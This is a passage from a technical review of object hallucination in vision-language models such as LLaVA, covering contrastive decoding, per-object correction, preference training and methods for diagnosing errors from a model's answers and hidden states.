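The last three rows come from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025). NoLan-Plus discriminates better than sampling, but ordinary greedy decoding gives almost the same rates. Greedy decoding's accuracy on the three MSCOCO sets is 87.1, 85.8 and 83.6 percent, against 87.1, 85.8 and 83.8 for NoLan-Plus. Sampling sometimes picks the less probable of "yes" and "no", and removing that randomness seems to account for all of this gain. The figures come from different papers, so small differences in setup could matter.

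Yin and colleagues found the same problem in visual contrastive decoding, a widely used version in which the second picture contains heavy noise. Like many such methods, it discards any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. In one of their examples, LLaVA gave "no" 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent. The rule removes "yes" because 8.8 is below 9.12, so sampling always returns "no". On the GQA photographs, this rule without the second picture produced most of the method's gain over ordinary sampling.

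With greedy decoding, visual contrastive decoding mainly moved the threshold, this time towards "yes". On the random set, where the model had leaned towards "no", this raised accuracy but almost quadrupled the share of absent objects that the model reported as present. On the adversarial set, that share rose from 9.0 to 21.2 percent, and accuracy fell from 83.6 to 81.9 percent.

The model hallucinated slightly less than usual when it answered from the noisy pictures alone, reporting about 1.5 percent of absent objects and only 55 percent of present ones. This second run therefore leaned towards "no", and subtracting it pushed the answers towards "yes". Without any picture, LLaVA's answers are closer to an even split between "yes" and "no", which may explain why NoLan-Plus kept the same yes/no threshold as greedy decoding.

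Yin and colleagues built two deliberately crude alternatives to show that such gains prove little. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of the two answers are close. The second, shown in the table's last row, reached 89.6 percent on the random set, a percentage point more than visual contrastive decoding.

Bendre and colleagues measured how much visual contrastive decoding changed the margin on each question. It moved the margin towards "yes" by an average of 3.3 for wrong "yes" answers and 3.6 for right ones. For 96.5 percent of the hallucinated objects, the margin moved further towards "yes". They also tried adding the same constant to every margin. The best constant, 0.84, raised accuracy from 85.5 to 86.9 percent, while the three contrastive methods they tested reached 85.0 to 85.9 percent. They chose the constant using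 the same questions they scored it on, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions can't have inflated the accuracy much.

The conclusion that the corrections are unrelated to hallucination is too strong for one of the three methods, self-introspective decoding, in which the second run keeps only the least useful visual tokens. This method raised the margin by 3.1 for correct "yes" answers and by 1.6 for hallucinated ones. That difference carries some information about whether the object is there, although the general push towards "yes" hides it. The analysis of margins also covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B.

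Captions have no "yes" or "no" to shift, but randomness in decoding still affects the results. Researchers often score captions with CHAIR, which checks the objects they mention against the photograph's annotations. In Bendre and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 57.4 percent of sampled captions named at least one absent object, compared with 57.2 percent under visual contrastive decoding and 50.0 percent under greedy decoding. When they replaced the contrastive correction with random noise of similar size, the figure was 51.4 percent.

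Ma and colleagues also compared their method with stronger baselines. Among shorter captions from the same model, 20.8 percent contained an invented object with beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences at once, and 18.4 percent did with their method. The difference is 12 captions out of 500, which could be due to chance. They also report that recall of real objects rose by 17 percent over the default settings, which wouldn't happen if the model had only become more cautious.

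### Correcting objects one at a time

Some newer methods intervene only where a caption seems likely to go wrong. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) uses a small verifier that checks each object as the model names it. If the verifier flags a mention as risky, the method backtracks, blocks the word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. On the captioning part of the AMBER benchmark, this cut the CHAIR score, the share of named objects that aren't in the picture, by 43.6 percent while keeping 99.6 percent of the coverage of real objects. A shift in threshold would normally lose more real objects than that, so the method seems to better distinguish real objects from absent ones. Some of the improvement may come from what the verifier learned in training, as with a probe.

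Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, address captions that drift away from the picture as they get longer. They save the hidden state *c* from the last position of the prompt, just before the model writes its first word, and mix it into the later states *h*:

new *h* = (1 − α)*h* + α*c*

In a logit-lens analysis, the decoder settled on its final candidates in earlier layers for real objects than for invented ones. A second version of the method therefore increases α when the decoder settles late. Both versions reduced invented objects on nearly all CHAIR measures for three models. The method can help only if *c* already contains the right evidence. It offers little for the lamp question, where the answer is the first word, which the model produces from *c* itself.

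Other repairs change the model's attention. *IKOD* (2025) adds a second branch of computation that merges text positions receiving little attention, so that the branch attends more to the image. It then combines this branch's output with the normal one. *IKOD* reports fewer hallucinations in eight models without a loss of recall. Like the attention boost in Veikherman and colleagues' study, this method should help only if the image positions hold good evidence.

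### Training the encoder or the decoder

Fu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of training and found that tuning the language model usually helped most. This may not hold for absent objects, which they didn't test.

Most training against hallucination works on the model's preferences between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, and training reduces

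loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺) ) − log( π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model, σ is the logistic function and β sets the scale. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply preference training to absent objects. They mask an object in a photograph, such as the sink in a kitchen, until a detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the masked photograph ten times, and they keep the photograph if at least five descriptions mention the missing object. They then build pairs of descriptions of these photographs that start identically and then diverge. The preferred sentence names only objects that the detector confirms, while the rejected one names at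 least one object that it doesn't. They report that the training reduced hallucination rates by up to 92 percent on standard benchmarks and preserved performance on general questions about pictures.

The training could also just teach the model to mention sinks less often in any kitchen, since that would reduce a loss that uses only the masked photographs. If the visual tokens are the same with and without a sink, the model can't learn anything else unless the encoder changes. Adding the original photographs, with a preference for descriptions that mention the sink, would reward the model for telling masked and original photographs apart. Yang and colleagues' own benchmark has a similar gap. Its yes/no questions cover only masked objects, so a model that always answers "no" would get a perfect score.

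The choice of preferred caption can create the same incentive. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) labels the caption with the smaller share of invented objects as preferred, and drops pairs with equal shares. A caption that names only the sofa has a share of zero, so it would be preferred to one that correctly names nine objects and invents a tenth. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) describes a common setup in which the model also receives a text description of the picture during training. If that description lists the objects, the model can learn to favour the right response by relying on the text, without getting better at using the picture.

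### Diagnosing a model from its answers

Someone who can only send pictures and questions to a model can still narrow down the fault. They can first photograph the same scene with and without the object, using a tripod so that the pictures have no traces of editing. After collecting pairs like this, they can ask the same question about each picture and calculate *d*′ and *c*.

Suppose a model reports a lamp in 95 percent of the rooms that have one and in 40 percent of the same rooms without it. Its sensitivity *d*′ is then 1.9 and its criterion *c* is −0.7. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would raise the average accuracy from 77.5 to 83 percent. Rewording the question or correcting the margin could achieve this gain, but the remaining errors need a different repair. Reversing the question ("Is the lamp missing?") helps show whether the model is biased towards the word "yes" or towards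 reporting lamps.

The next test is to have the model choose between the two photographs of a pair, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or the second. If the model doesn't accept two pictures, the tester can compare its probability of "yes" for each. With a *d*′ of 1.9, the model would correctly order two photographs drawn at random from the two groups 91 percent of the time. If it does clearly better than that within pairs, something common to both photographs was distorting its yes/no answers. This could be a language prior that is stronger for some objects than for others, which would be a use failure, or something lamp-like elsewhere in the room. A choice between two objects, such as a lamp and a dog, is less informative because the model can ignore the lamp.

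Asking the question without the picture shows which answer the model favours from the text alone. If it favours "no" but reports a lamp that isn't there when given the picture, a text-only prior can't be the cause of the error.

The next test is to crop the photograph to the places where a lamp could be and make two copies of each crop, one enlarged and one at its original size on a plain background. If only the enlarged copy corrects the answer, the model probably lacked visual detail, and higher resolution should help. If both do, the rest of the room was causing the error, either by confusing the encoder or by making a lamp seem likely. The test also needs the same crops from the photographs that do have a lamp, because a model may say "no" more often to any small fragment.

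### Diagnosing a model from its hidden states

Researchers with access to the hidden states can locate the evidence by training a probe to detect the lamp from the visual tokens, using photographs of other rooms. They can then compare the probe's results on the rooms where the model wrongly answered "yes" with its results on the same rooms with a lamp, using both the individual patches and their average. If the probe fails with both the patches and the average, an encoding failure is likely, and a stronger probe or a second encoder can check that. Running the probe before and after the projector shows whether the projector is responsible.

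If the probe succeeds at the visual tokens but a second probe fails at the last position, this suggests that the evidence isn't reaching that position. The easiest repair to try is moving the question after the image, followed by increasing attention to the image and training the decoder.

If both probes succeed, an intervention is still needed to test whether the answer depends on the information they detect. This can be done by running the model on the room without a lamp and copying in the last position's hidden state from the run with the lamp, one layer at a time. If the margin moves towards "yes" well before the final layer, evidence about the lamp has reached the last position by then and affects the answer. A wrong "yes" then probably means that a prior or a bias outweighs that evidence, and contrastive decoding or a corrected threshold is worth trying. If the margin stays the same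 until the last few layers, the decoder may not be using the information the probes detect, and training the decoder is more promising.

The last step is to test the chosen repair on new pairs, report the answers for present and absent objects separately, and compare the repair with greedy decoding and with adding the best single constant to every margin. If the constant does as well, the repair has only moved the threshold, and the constant takes less compute.
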